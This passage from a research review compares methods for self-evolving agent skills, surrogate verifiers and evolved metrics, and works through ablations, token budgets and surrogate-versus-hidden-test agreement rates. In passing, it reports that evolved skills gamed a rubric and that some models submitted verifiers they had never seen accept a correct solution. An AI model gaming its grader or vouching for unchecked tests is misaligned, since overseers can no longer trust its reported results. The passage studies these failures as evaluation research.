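Gao and colleagues also examined 25 cases in which the revised skill did not pass. In 14 of them, the skill contained the right guidance but the executor did not follow it properly. Incorrect or harmful revisions caused another five failures, so the rollback rule stops some harmful edits but not all. In four cases the system didn't find the passage that needed changing, and the cause of the other two was unclear.

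### Evolving the metric along with the skill

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Double Ratchet, a system that evolves a metric for judging the work alongside the skills that produce it. The metric consists of small detectors, each checking for a particular defect. For a business report, one detector might flag figures without sources, and another might flag recommendations that contradict the data.

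The system tries different combinations of detectors and favours those that agree with ten reference items. It also uses consensus on a larger set of unlabelled outputs to limit which metrics it accepts. People can read each detector, so they can see why an output scored low and repair a bad detector without replacing the whole metric.

Agreement with the ten reference items is weak evidence after a long search. If each item has a pass/fail label and a random metric has an even chance of matching each one, the metric has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A system that tried 1,000 independent random metrics would have about a 62% chance of finding at least one that matched every label. Real detectors aren't random, but the calculation illustrates the problem.

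Double Ratchet therefore has a second reference set, called a held-out anchor, which the metric search never reads. A metric that agrees with the ten items only by chance will probably do badly on the held-out anchor.

These references were essential. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on them, the metric became a detector that was no longer useful for judging the work. Consensus on unlabelled outputs was not enough to prevent this.

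The other half of Double Ratchet manages a library of skills. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had found that a library that keeps adding skills can get worse, with the agent retrieving irrelevant ones and its performance no longer improving. Double Ratchet creates, revises and retires skills based on how well they perform. This makes the metric more important, since a bad one could lead the system to discard useful skills and keep harmful ones.

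### How much of the gain Double Ratchet keeps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the system on short programming problems, database queries for businesses, and report writing. They ran the same skill loop with their evolved metric and with the best signal available for each task. This was either ground truth or, where no ground truth existed, the best available rubric. The share of the gain that the evolved metric retained is

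(score with the evolved metric − starting score) / (score with the best available signal − starting score).

Double Ratchet retained between 88% and 110% of the gain that the best available signal produced on held-out work. If that signal raised a score from 50% to 60%, retaining 88% of the gain would mean a final score of 58.8%, and 110% would mean 61%. A result can exceed 100% without the evolved metric being more accurate than the truth, because the skill loop involves chance and a rubric can be a poor guide to what makes a report good.

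This is encouraging evidence that a few references can replace a full set of verdicts. But the percentages alone don't show how much the skills improved. Keeping 100% of a two-point gain would be much less useful than keeping 88% of a 20-point gain.

Double Ratchet also relies on ground truth more openly than OpenSkill or SelfEvoSkill. It needs ten trustworthy references and a separate set for checking the metric, though not a hidden test for every new task. Like VeriHarness, it therefore suits a company with a lot of similar work better than someone with a single unfamiliar task.

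| Method | Main replacement for the verdict | Ground truth that remains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSkill | Tests based on public facts | None during revision, apart from the disputed bit |
| SelfEvoSkill | A run without the skill, and checks from the task description | Hidden tests choose the better of two finished skills for the reported score |
| Double Ratchet | An evolved set of defect detectors | Ten reference items and a held-out set |

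### What an agent loses without benchmark scores

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related setting. Its method revises an agent's instructions and skills during a task, along with the instructions for checking its work. The checker inspects the files or application directly. In one budgeting task, the checker at first looked only at labels and headings, but a revised version read the expense and revenue cells to recalculate the totals.

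The system adopts a new checking procedure only if it produces a better-supported report on the same work. It adopts new instructions for the agent only if their output wins a separate comparison. Neither decision uses benchmark scores or reference answers.

Lin and colleagues compared this method with HGM, a search method that they ran both with and without benchmark scores. All versions used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table shows pass rates on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, and on τ³-bench banking.

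| Method | AutomationBench | Banking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| HGM without benchmark scores | 31.8% | 41.2% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| HGM with benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Verify by Doing achieved about 70% of the gain that HGM made with benchmark scores. Comparing HGM with and without those scores isolates their effect better, because the search method stays the same. Without them, HGM did 10.8 points worse on AutomationBench and 15.2 points worse on banking. Some of that difference may come from using the same benchmark to guide the search and score the result, which makes it easier to select a lucky success. Even so, good outside feedback seems to help a lot, though an agent can clearly improve without it.

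### The objection about validation

OpenSkill, SelfEvoSkill and Double Ratchet are meant for situations without a reliable verdict, but their developers tested them where hidden tests or other references existed. This is not a problem in itself, because researchers need a way to find out whether a method works, and they can hide the tests during revision and use them only at the end.

The harder problem is that tasks with hidden tests may suit these methods unusually well. SkillsBench includes only tasks that code can check. Such tasks also make it easier for OpenSkill to write assertions and for SelfEvoSkill to extract requirements. In practice, work often lacks tests because people can't easily specify what a good result is.

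Double Ratchet's report-writing experiment comes closer to this kind of work, since the reports had no reference answers. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to compare the evolved metric with a rubric and an independent judge, which could also be wrong. The judge still helped by catching evolved skills that gamed the rubric.

Hidden tests also reveal errors that a system can't find with its own measurements. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes this problem in systems that use a verifier to decide which outputs to accept. If the verifier consistently misses one kind of error, the accepted work can get a nearly perfect score from the verifier while its true accuracy fails to improve. OpenSkill's surrogate agreed with the hidden tests on only 60.7% of tasks, which Yan and colleagues couldn't have discovered without those tests.

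A user could get a similar warning by asking an expert to check a sample of finished work. This would take much less work than checking every revision, and it would give some idea of how often the surrogate approves bad results. If there is only one task, though, the expert would have to judge that task's result, and the method was supposed to do without that verdict.

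## Does surrogate feedback raise the true pass rate?

The most direct test of a surrogate is an ablation, in which researchers remove part of a system and measure the change in its hidden-test score. Ablations of CoEvoSkills, reSolve, SkillLift and OpenSkill all lowered the score.

| System | Part removed | Benchmark and model | Full system | Reduced system | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
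| CoEvoSkills | Surrogate tests and failure reports | SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.1% | 41.1% | 30.0 |
| reSolve | Ranking by surrogate score | SkillsBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.9% | 66.0% | 8.9 |
| SkillLift | Revision of the rubric | SkillsBench, GPT-5.4-mini | 62.5% | 42.5% | 20.0 |
| SkillLift | Revision of the rubric | SkillsBench, GLM-5.1 | 75.1% | 59.8% | 15.3 |
| SkillLift | Revision of the rubric | SkillsBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.3% | 65.5% | 8.8 |
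| OpenSkill | Surrogate tests | SocialMaze, Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.7% | 80.6% | 2.1 |

The drops in pass rate vary a lot, partly because the researchers removed different parts of their systems. In some cases, they may also have removed more than the surrogate.

### CoEvoSkills without its surrogate

In the reduced version of CoEvoSkills, the generator sent each draft of the skill straight to the hidden tests. If the draft failed, the generator was told only that it had failed and tried again, for up to five rounds. The finished skills passed 41.1% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that had no skill but read some background material before each task. It passed 42.4%, a difference of about one task out of 85.

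The two conditions weren't quite equal, so the five rounds may have been more useful than this result suggests. The background material is a document that Zhang and colleagues wrote for each task, and it isn't part of SkillsBench. According to Tan and colleagues, who ran the released software, the generator reads the document while it evolves a skill, but the executor doesn't have it in the final evaluation. The agent without a skill could use the document during the task. So the five rounds produced skills about as useful as the document, though apparently no better.

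Each reduced version ran only once, while the 71.1% is an average of five runs. Chance is still unlikely to explain a 30-point drop, because two simpler methods in the same study had standard deviations of 3.1 and 5.2 points between runs.

The attempt limits also differed. The full system could make 15 repairs on top of its five hidden-test rounds, while the reduced one had five rounds in total. However, the full system averaged only 4.1 checks per task, including 2.4 rounds of hidden tests. It can't have used many of the extra repairs on most tasks, so the limits probably explain only a small part of the gap.

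A bigger problem is that the reduced generator apparently didn't have the log of the failed run. Zhang and colleagues describe it as revising the skill using only the pass/fail signal. Researchers who see no need for a surrogate rely on that log as well as the verdict. The CoEvoSkills ablation is therefore good evidence that a surrogate's report is better than a fail result alone, but it doesn't compare the surrogate with a careful reading of the log.

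### Ranking in reSolve

Liu and colleagues removed much less of the surrogate feedback. Their generator still received descriptions of the failed surrogate checks, but the system could no longer use surrogate scores to choose which candidates to develop. The average score fell from 74.9% to 66.0%, a drop of 8.9 points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). The interval reflects variation between tasks but not between runs of skill evolution, because each version had only one run.

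Some of the drop may be unrelated to ranking. The 74.9% includes the keep-better rule, which falls back on the human-written skills. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that follows a single chain of revisions instead of several candidates, and it scored 59.4%, below the human-written skills' 60.1%. The keep-better rule would have prevented this, so Liu and colleagues apparently didn't apply it to that version.

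If Liu and colleagues also left the rule out of the version without ranking, the fair comparison is with reSolve's evolved skills alone. Those skills earned a full pass in 169 of 258 final trials, or 65.5%. Partial credit added between two and three points to the other conditions, which suggests an average score of about 68% for these skills. Ranking would then have contributed about two points instead of 8.9. Liu and colleagues don't say which versions used the rule, so the true contribution could be anywhere from about two to 8.9 points.

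### A rubric that never learns from the hidden tests

SkillLift's ablation keeps the surrogate but stops correcting it. The generator still gets feedback on every criterion, but the hidden tests no longer influence the rubric's criteria.

All versions started with existing skills, so the scores of the human-written ones help to show how much this feedback achieved.

| Model | Human-written skills | SkillLift, rubric never revised | Full SkillLift |
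|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 41.4% | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4% | 59.8% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.1% | 65.5% | 74.3% |

Detailed feedback from an uncorrected rubric added almost nothing to the scores of two of the three models. It added 15 points on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Kang and Wen don't explain why. The overall scores don't show that the uncorrected rubric did harm, since all three models scored higher with it than with the human-written skills. Kang and Wen argue that such a rubric gives confident but wrong guidance, and that may have happened on some tasks.

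It's also unclear whether the reduced version still used the hidden tests to choose the best skill after each round. Kang and Wen say only that it amounts to "naïve self-evolution". If it didn't use them, the drop combines the effects of losing rubric revision and losing that selection.

Either way, this supports using hidden tests to correct a surrogate more than it supports surrogates themselves. Kang and Wen didn't test a version without a rubric, where the generator would get the hidden-test scores and logs directly.

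### Retrieval and surrogate tests in OpenSkill

Yan and colleagues tested the two main parts of OpenSkill, web research and surrogate tests, separately, but only on SocialMaze. A skill written with neither scored 74.5%. Web research alone raised the score to 80.6%, surrogate tests alone raised it to 80.8%, and using both raised it to 82.7%.

OpenSkill's research and surrogate tests fix some of the same errors, since their separate gains add up to 12.4 points but the combined gain was only 8.2. For example, the generator could find a missing rule on a web page or work it out after a failed test. When added after the research, the surrogate tests raised the pass rate by only 2.1 points.

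The same agent scored 81.6% with no skill. Writing a skill without help therefore lowered the score by seven points, and the surrogate tests alone recovered most but not all of that loss. Even the complete system scored barely higher than the agent with no skill, so an ablation on SkillsBench, where OpenSkill helped much more, would have been more useful.

### Detailed feedback in chip design

None of these ablations varies detailed feedback and skill evolution separately. *Trace2Skill* (Du and Pinckney, 2026) does, for agents that design computer chips. (Another paper on agent skills has the same main title.) In each task, an agent has to find the relevant files in a large collection of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and edit the design so that it passes hidden tests. The starting agent solved nine of 24 tasks, and the main experiment used eight of the tasks it failed.

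In two of the four conditions, the executor could ask for feedback up to three times during an attempt. A tool ran the hidden tests on a copy of the executor's work and returned whether it passed, how many tests it passed, the stage at which it failed, and a short hint. The executor never got the tests or the reference solution.

Two conditions also used skill evolution. For each task, the system went through five generations of four skills and ran every skill four times. One model drew lessons from the logs, and another used those lessons to revise the best skill.

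| Condition | Attempts | Pass rate | Tasks passed at least once (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | 32 | 0% | 0 |
| Starting skill with detailed feedback | 32 | 12.5% | 2 |
| Evolved skills | 640 | 27.0% | 3 |
| Evolved skills with detailed feedback | 640 | 33.6% | 6 |

Detailed feedback helped with and without skill evolution. But the last column exaggerates the effect of evolution, because the evolved skills had 80 chances to pass each task and the starting skill had four. One of the six tasks in the bottom row passed just once in 80 attempts. The pass rates are a better guide, although they come from the same runs used to develop the skills.

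The gain from adding feedback to evolution came from three tasks. The pass rates correspond to about 173 passes without feedback and 215 with it. The three tasks never passed without feedback but passed 47 times with it, and 35 of those passes were on a single task about a small processor. The other five tasks had slightly fewer passes in total with feedback than without it.

In the processor task, the useful detail concerned how the design was built. The design worked in the agent's own simulations, but the hidden tests couldn't compile it. The feedback led the agent to correct the list of files and the way they included one another, and all 35 successful attempts used the tool. A surrogate might have missed this problem because it would have had to write its own build procedure, which could have accepted the same faulty arrangement as the agent's did.

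This feedback came from the hidden tests, so the study isn't evidence for surrogate feedback. It doesn't isolate the effect of detailed feedback either, because every use of the tool also returned a pass or fail. The executor could use these results to correct its work up to three times before the result that counted, so some of the improvement could have come from knowing pass or fail alone.

### When a rival group runs both methods

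Researchers also compare complete methods, and their own usually wins. They know it best and have spent the most time tuning it. Comparing two other methods in the same study may be fairer, since the researchers have less reason to care which of those does better.

Kang and Wen ran SkillOpt, which has no surrogate, and CoEvoSkills on two benchmarks with three models each.

| Benchmark | Model | SkillOpt | CoEvoSkills |
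|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 58.2% | 52.5% |
| SkillsBench | GLM-5.1 | 70.5% | 66.6% |
| SkillsBench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| WildClawBench | GPT-5.4 | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| WildClawBench | GLM-5.1 | 62.0% | 55.9% |
| WildClawBench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.5% | 54.7% |

SkillOpt outscored CoEvoSkills in all six settings, by 2.1 to 6.1 points. CoEvoSkills still outscored human-written skills by 8 to 16 points on SkillsBench. On WildClawBench, it gained about one point or less with GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while SkillOpt gained about six or seven.

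Neither method ran as its developers intended. SkillOpt normally develops one skill for a family of tasks, but Kang and Wen ran it at a smaller scale and turned off three of its components, including its record of rejected edits. CoEvoSkills normally starts with an empty folder and a background document, but they started it with existing skills. These changes could have lowered one method's performance more than the other's. Because the changes applied in every setting, the six results aren't independent confirmations.

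Tan and colleagues compared CoEvoSkills with SkillRevise, which builds its diagnoses from feedback on the hidden tests. They used GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks: SkillsBench, a set of real-world tasks from SkillLearnBench, and a difficult set of software tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench. All methods started with the same skills.

| Method | SkillsBench (87) | SkillLearnBench (50) | SWE-Skills-Bench-Hard (70) | Total (207) |
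|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial skill | 35 | 21 | 34 | 90 |
| SkillRevise | 52 | 36 | 36 | 124 |
| CoEvoSkills | 52 | 29 | 42 | 123 |
| SkillPlumber | 59 | 39 | 45 | 143 |

SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills have almost identical totals, but they did well on different tasks. SkillRevise repaired 15 of the 29 initial failures on SkillLearnBench, compared with eight for CoEvoSkills. On the software tasks, CoEvoSkills repaired eight of 36 and SkillRevise only two. The SkillRevise paper also reported smaller gains on these software tasks, which it attributed to long procedures and repository-specific problems. It isn't clear why CoEvoSkills did better on the software tasks, and each difference is only six or seven tasks.

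The set-up may have favoured SkillRevise. Its procedure produced the initial skills, and its developers had chosen the SkillLearnBench and software tasks. CoEvoSkills ran without its background documents because no other method had an equivalent. That was reasonable for a comparison of revision methods, but background material added about 12 points in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. The results on the 123 tasks therefore apply to an altered version of CoEvoSkills.

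### How much comes from trying again

On SkillsBench, both rival methods raised the number of solved tasks from 35 to 52, but repeated attempts without any revision solved almost as many. When Tan and colleagues ran the unchanged initial skills five more times, 48 of the 87 tasks passed at least once, or 51 counting the original attempt.

Six attempts with an unrevised skill solved almost as many tasks as CoEvoSkills or SkillRevise did. SkillPlumber's 59 is harder to explain by repeated attempts, but SkillPlumber has no surrogate.

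CoEvoSkills may still have repaired some skills. It ran the hidden tests only about twice for each initial failure, so it had far fewer chances to get a lucky pass than the repeated attempts did. Its finished skills also passed more often than its initial ones when Tan and colleagues later reran them, while SkillRevise's passed only slightly more often. But a count of tasks that passed at least once isn't enough to show that surrogate feedback improved the skills.

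None of the surrogate ablations includes a control that gives the original skill as many fresh attempts as the surrogate version received. With this control in CoEvoSkills, for instance, the difference between the two versions would be a much better estimate of what the revisions achieved.

### Matching budgets and counting tokens

A fair comparison also needs equal budgets, and which budget to equalize depends on what is scarce. If hidden-test verdicts are scarce, both methods should get the same number of verdicts, even though the one with a surrogate can make extra repairs between them. If computing power is scarce, both should get the same number of tokens or runs, including the runs that the surrogate inspects.

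Tan and colleagues' results differ a lot under the two standards. Each method could use up to five hidden-test rounds per failed task. CoEvoSkills averaged 11.6 revisions per failed task but sent only 2.0 of them to the hidden tests, while SkillRevise averaged 4.1 and tested them all. CoEvoSkills solved nearly as many tasks as SkillRevise, using about 230 hidden-test verdicts across the 117 initial failures, compared with about 480 for SkillRevise.

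The saving was greatest on the software tasks, where CoEvoSkills made eight repairs from about 50 verdicts. SkillRevise made two from about 170.

But the surrogate didn't save many tokens. The records are complete for two of the benchmarks, and the table includes the runs needed to test each revision.

| Method | SkillLearnBench, million tokens | Repairs | SWE-Skills-Bench-Hard, million tokens | Repairs |
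|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRevise | 109.3 | 15 | 286.9 | 2 |
| CoEvoSkills | 128.7 | 8 | 260.5 | 8 |
| SkillPlumber | 214.8 | 18 | 517.8 | 11 |

Across both benchmarks, CoEvoSkills used 389 million tokens for 16 repairs and SkillRevise used 396 million for 17. Writing tests, explaining failures and making the additional revisions used about as many tokens as the avoided hidden-test runs would have. On SkillsBench, where there is no token total for SkillRevise, CoEvoSkills used 15.4 million tokens per repair and SkillPlumber used 21.5 million. SkillPlumber made seven more repairs than CoEvoSkills, and the extra repairs may well have been on harder tasks.

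Kang and Wen matched tokens more directly by giving SkillOpt and CoEvoSkills twice SkillLift's default budget. CoEvoSkills needed 2.1 to 2.2 times as many tokens as SkillLift to reach a high pass rate on a task, and SkillOpt needed 2.6 to 2.7 times as many.

Here the two methods with surrogates used fewer tokens than the one without. But Kang and Wen left out tasks on which a method never reached the threshold, so a method that fails on difficult tasks can look efficient. SkillOpt used more tokens than CoEvoSkills to reach the threshold but had higher final scores, so it isn't obvious which used computing power better.

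SkillLift's own saving makes sense because its verifier doesn't run the skill. Surrogates that inspect finished work can't save nearly as much.

### Detailed feedback and surrogate approval

There is fairly good evidence that detailed feedback raises the true pass rate if the details come from the hidden tests. In the earlier EvoSkill v2 experiment, the generator produced better skills with detailed information than with verdicts and logs alone. The chip-design agents also did better with it, although the extra verdicts may have helped them and much of the gain came from one task.

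The case for surrogate feedback is weaker, mainly because nobody has compared it fairly with the alternative. A fair comparison would give the same generator a verdict and a log in one condition, and add a surrogate's report in the other. Both conditions would need the same number of runs, and the researchers would have to test the finished skills several times. CoEvoSkills comes closest, but its reduced version didn't get an equal number of attempts and apparently didn't get the logs either.

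A surrogate's explanations still likely help a generator that would otherwise know only that it failed. A 30-point drop is too large to dismiss, even with the problems in that ablation. It is also encouraging that CoEvoSkills nearly tied with SkillRevise, since CoEvoSkills relied on a surrogate's guesses while SkillRevise had feedback from the real tests. But SkillOpt's results suggest that a generator with verdicts, logs and enough attempts can do at least as well without a surrogate.

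There is less evidence that a surrogate's approval is useful in itself. No ablation of CoEvoSkills keeps the failure reports and removes only the rule that a skill must pass the surrogate's tests before it is run on the hidden ones. In reSolve, using surrogate scores to choose candidates may have added nine points or only about two. For now, the clearest benefit of requiring approval is fewer runs of the hidden tests.

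## How often surrogate and hidden tests disagree, and why

A surrogate's approval is useful only if the skills it approves pass the hidden tests more often than the skills it rejects. OpenSkill provides the clearest evidence because Yan and colleagues ran the hidden tests on every finished skill, including those that had failed the surrogate's tests. Their percentages for 84 SkillsBench tasks convert to the following counts.

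| | Hidden tests pass | Hidden tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate passes | 33 | 25 (false passes) | 58 |
| Surrogate fails | 8 (false alarms) | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

OpenSkill's surrogate passed 58 skills, of which 33 also passed the hidden tests, a precision of 56.9%. Those 33 were among 41 skills that passed the hidden tests, so recall was 80.5%. The surrogate and hidden tests agreed on 51 of 84 tasks (60.7%), with 33 skills passing both and 18 failing both. A surrogate that rejected every skill would have agreed with the hidden tests on 43 tasks, only eight fewer.

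Overall, a skill has a 49% chance of passing the hidden tests (41 of 84 cases). That chance rises to 57% after a surrogate pass (33 of 58) and falls to 31% after a surrogate failure (8 of 26).

The association between surrogate approval and passing the hidden tests is probably real (p = 0.035), but with only 58 approved skills, their 57% pass rate has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The surrogate rejects few good skills, but it approved 25 of the 43 that failed the hidden tests. A user who relied on its approval would be wrong 43% of the time. This makes it hard to accept Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the surrogate tracks the hidden tests closely enough to control skill generation on its own.

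### What OpenSkill counts as a pass

A pass in this table means any reward above zero. Each skill ran five times, so one success in five seems to be enough. According to an appendix, every run had to succeed, but that can't be right, because if 41 of the 84 tasks had passed every run, the average pass rate would have been at least 48.8%. It was 43.6% with Opus 4.6 and 42.1% with GPT-5.2.

This lenient standard makes the surrogate look slightly more accurate than it would be for most users, who would run a skill only once. If the table describes the Opus skills, an average of 43.6% over 84 tasks is equivalent to 36.6 tasks that always pass. The eight false alarms can account for at most eight of these, so the 33 skills that passed both kinds of test must account for at least 28.6. A single run of an approved skill would therefore succeed between 49% and 57% of the time.

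### Pass rates after escalation

CoEvoSkills runs the hidden tests only on skills that have passed the surrogate's tests, so every rejection by the hidden tests is a false pass by the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it can be estimated from their averages. The 85 tasks averaged 2.4 rounds of hidden tests, or about 204 rounds in total. On ten tasks, no skill got a perfect score. The other 75 tasks had one passing round each, because revision stops at the first pass. So skills passed in about 37% of the rounds (75 of 204), and the other 63% were false passes by the surrogate.

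The same calculation works for the rerun of CoEvoSkills by Tan and colleagues. On the 52 SkillsBench tasks that the initial skill had failed, CoEvoSkills used an average of 2.0 hidden-test rounds per task, or about 104 in total, and only 17 of those rounds (16%) passed. The estimates are 11% for SkillLearnBench and 16% for the software tasks.

Task difficulty could explain most of the gap between 37% and 16%. Tan and colleagues' 16% excludes the 35 tasks that the initial skill had already solved. If those tasks had gone through the same procedure and passed on their first escalation, the total would be 52 passes from about 139 escalations, or 37%, matching the original study. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different models and slightly different tasks, and the rerun left out the background documents.

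The odds calculation leads to the same conclusion. A pass on OpenSkill's surrogate multiplies the odds by 1.38, and a failure multiplies them by 0.47. The table below applies these multipliers to three hypothetical sets of skills.

| Skills that would pass the hidden tests | Chance after a surrogate pass | Chance after a surrogate failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 32% |
| 30% | 37% | 17% |
| 12% | 16% | 6% |

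The same surrogate could therefore produce all three pass rates found so far if the tasks differed in difficulty. It's still unknown whether the surrogates in these studies were equally good, because nobody measured how many skills in CoEvoSkills would have passed without the surrogate's selection.

The escalation figures also count difficult tasks more than once. If the skill for one task passes on its first escalation and the skill for another fails all five, the pass rate is one in six, although half the tasks succeeded. The figures don't measure false alarms either.

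### Model-written tests on fixed solutions

Researchers can measure both kinds of error by running model-written tests on solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks, such as changing a customer's order or repairing a software project. Each model received the task's instruction and environment but no solution. The researchers ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, including correct solutions that took an unusual route and incorrect ones designed to fool a verifier.

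*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 291 requirements from real Python projects. The agent wrote checks for one requirement at a time and could read a program that was supposed to meet it. A good set of checks had to reject a version that violated the requirement and accept every correct version.

| Tests | Correct work accepted | Faulty work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSkill's surrogate | 80% | 42% |
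| VerifierBench, GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 95% |
| VerifierBench, Kimi K3 | 70% | 83% |
| SpecGuardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 82% |
| SpecGuardBench, GLM-5.3 | 85% | 74% |

VerifierBench found the opposite error pattern to OpenSkill. All 19 models were better at rejecting faulty work (79% to 96% rejected) than at accepting correct work (21% to 70% accepted). At GPT-6 Astra's average rates, a pass would multiply the odds of success by about 12, compared with 1.4 in OpenSkill.

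Revision probably explains part of this difference. The solutions in VerifierBench stay fixed, but in OpenSkill the generator keeps changing a skill that fails the surrogate's tests. If those tests wrongly require a particular date format, the generator can adopt it, and the false alarm won't be among the eight in OpenSkill's final count. An error that the tests miss prompts no repair, so it remains as a false pass.

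The faulty work also differs. Many incorrect solutions in VerifierBench are incomplete or contain a deliberate mistake, which may be easier to detect than the errors that remain after a capable model has revised its work several times. Yin and colleagues' results are good evidence that models write unfair tests, but they probably overstate how many bad skills a surrogate would catch during skill evolution.

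### How broad coverage can go with low agreement

Yan and colleagues also checked whether their surrogate tested the right things by having Opus 4.6 compare each hidden test with the surrogate's tests on 15 sampled tasks. For 120 of the 135 hidden tests, or 88.9%, at least one surrogate test had the same purpose. Despite this broad coverage, the surrogate agrees with the hidden tests on only 61% of tasks.

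The surrogate and hidden tests disagree partly because a skill has to pass every hidden test, so one gap in the surrogate's coverage is enough for a false pass. The 15 tasks average nine hidden tests each, and the surrogate missed the purpose of one of them on average. If these gaps were spread at random, the surrogate would cover all nine purposes on only 0.889⁹, or 35%, of tasks. Real gaps probably cluster on certain tasks, so the true share is likely higher.

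Two tests can also have the same purpose and give different results. For example, Yan and colleagues mention checking numerical accuracy within a tolerance. A surrogate test would still have this purpose if its tolerance were a hundred times too wide or if it compared the answer with the wrong number. The judge was also the model that wrote the surrogate tests for the Opus skills, so whatever led it to write an inadequate test might also lead it to judge that test adequate.

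Coverage doesn't account for unnecessary tests. The surrogate wrote a median of 3.4 times as many test functions as the benchmark and an average of 15.3 more assertions per task, mostly about formats, data types and boundary values. That suggests about 24 surrogate assertions on a task with nine hidden tests. If each assertion had an independent 1% chance of rejecting correct work, about one correct skill in five would fail at least one.

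The 25 false passes fit this explanation. In 12 cases, the work passed an average of 81% of the hidden tests, in another 11 it passed an average of 52%, and in only two did it fail every test. In most of these cases, much of the work was good, but a hidden pass requires the work to pass every test.

### Unstated thresholds

A task may require an accurate answer without saying how accurate. In the earthquake task, the hidden tests allow an error of 0.01 km. A surrogate without this figure might allow 1%, or about 39 km, and pass many answers that the hidden tests would fail. The exoplanet surrogate's 1% tolerance had this effect, although that task stated the required precision. Yan and colleagues similarly describe their 12 near misses as largely correct work with a few edge-case failures that the surrogate could not predict.

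Because the surrogate doesn't know the thresholds, stricter tests would prevent some of these false passes but cause more false alarms. Three of OpenSkill's eight false alarms came from excessive strictness. In those cases, the work passed 89% to 97% of the surrogate's assertions and typically failed one or two, on edge cases that the hidden tests didn't check. The missing thresholds are as much a fault in the task description as in the surrogate, and a user could often fix this by stating the required precision.

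### The surrogate's own errors

In the other five false alarms in OpenSkill, the surrogate's tests could not be written or run properly, so correct work scored zero. Most of these tasks were unusual, such as patching a security flaw, fixing a build system or working with a proof assistant. Yan and colleagues think their Python testing framework is unsuitable for such tasks. Without these five tasks, recall would be 33 of 36, or 92%.

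Similar breakdowns may also have inflated the agreement rate. A surrogate that fails every skill agrees with the hidden tests whenever the skill is bad, so some of the 18 shared failures could be coincidental. Yan and colleagues analysed only the disagreements and don't say how many of the 18 came from working surrogate tests.

In VerifierBench, verifiers that rejected every solution to a task, good or bad, caused between 88% and 96% of all wrongful rejections for nine models with detailed records. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless one for looking up a customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that tool, so the verifier rejected them all. In a retail task, a list of keywords for office items omitted headphones, and the verifier again rejected every correct solution.

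The models had tested their verifiers on their own solutions before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 verifiers with unjustified requirements. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that happened to satisfy the requirement. In the other eight, the model submitted the verifier even though it had never got a correct solution to pass. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort changed the overall score by about one point or less.

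A model that does a task well may still be poor at writing tests for it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and break. They counted a test as successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. The model that wrote the best programs had a test success rate of 49.9%, compared with 82.6% for the best test writer. CoEvoSkills uses the same model as generator and surrogate, so choosing a model because it writes skills well could leave the system with weak tests.

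### Blind spots shared with the generator

A surrogate may miss an error because it makes the same mistake as the generator. This can happen because the surrogate reads the generator's work, because both read the same misleading instruction, or because similar models tend to reason alike. CoEvoSkills and OpenSkill isolate the surrogate so that it can't read the generator's work, but reSolve doesn't.

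There is good evidence that tests catch more faults when the model writing them can't see the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) collected faulty programs written by five models. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently of it. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. The independent tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the study excluded programs with obvious ones.

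Zhong and colleagues found a larger effect when they showed agents a program that violated the written requirement, even though they had told the agents to follow the requirement if the two conflicted. The share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5's checks caught the violation fell from 66% to 33%, and the share on which they rejected the correct program rose from 4% to 31%. GPT-5.6 Sol still caught most violations but also rejected the correct program more often. A surrogate that reads a faulty skill could make the same errors, which is a reason to isolate it from the skill.

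Isolation doesn't help if the instruction is misleading, because the generator and the surrogate both read it. *Verification Trap* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt falsely stated that a program's input would always be a sorted list. Models asked to write additional tests included fewer unsorted lists, which were the inputs most likely to expose a program that relied on the false statement.

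It's less clear whether the surrogate should be a different model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) planted 46 faults in three small software services. A verifier in a new session found more of them than the builder model's own tests did, though it occasionally wrote a wrong test. Using a verifier from another company didn't improve detection. However, the original programs were correct, so the builder's tests were incomplete rather than wrong. The study is therefore better evidence that a new session tests more things than that it avoids repeating the builder's misunderstandings.

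Incomplete tests seem to be more common than tests that share an error with the code. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which an agent had submitted incorrect code after checking it. The checks left out important cases in 73% of the runs, and in 70% the agent relied on generic consistency checks that incorrect code could satisfy. The tests and the code shared an error in 28.5%. A run could have several of these faults, and the exact percentages are uncertain because language models did the classifying.

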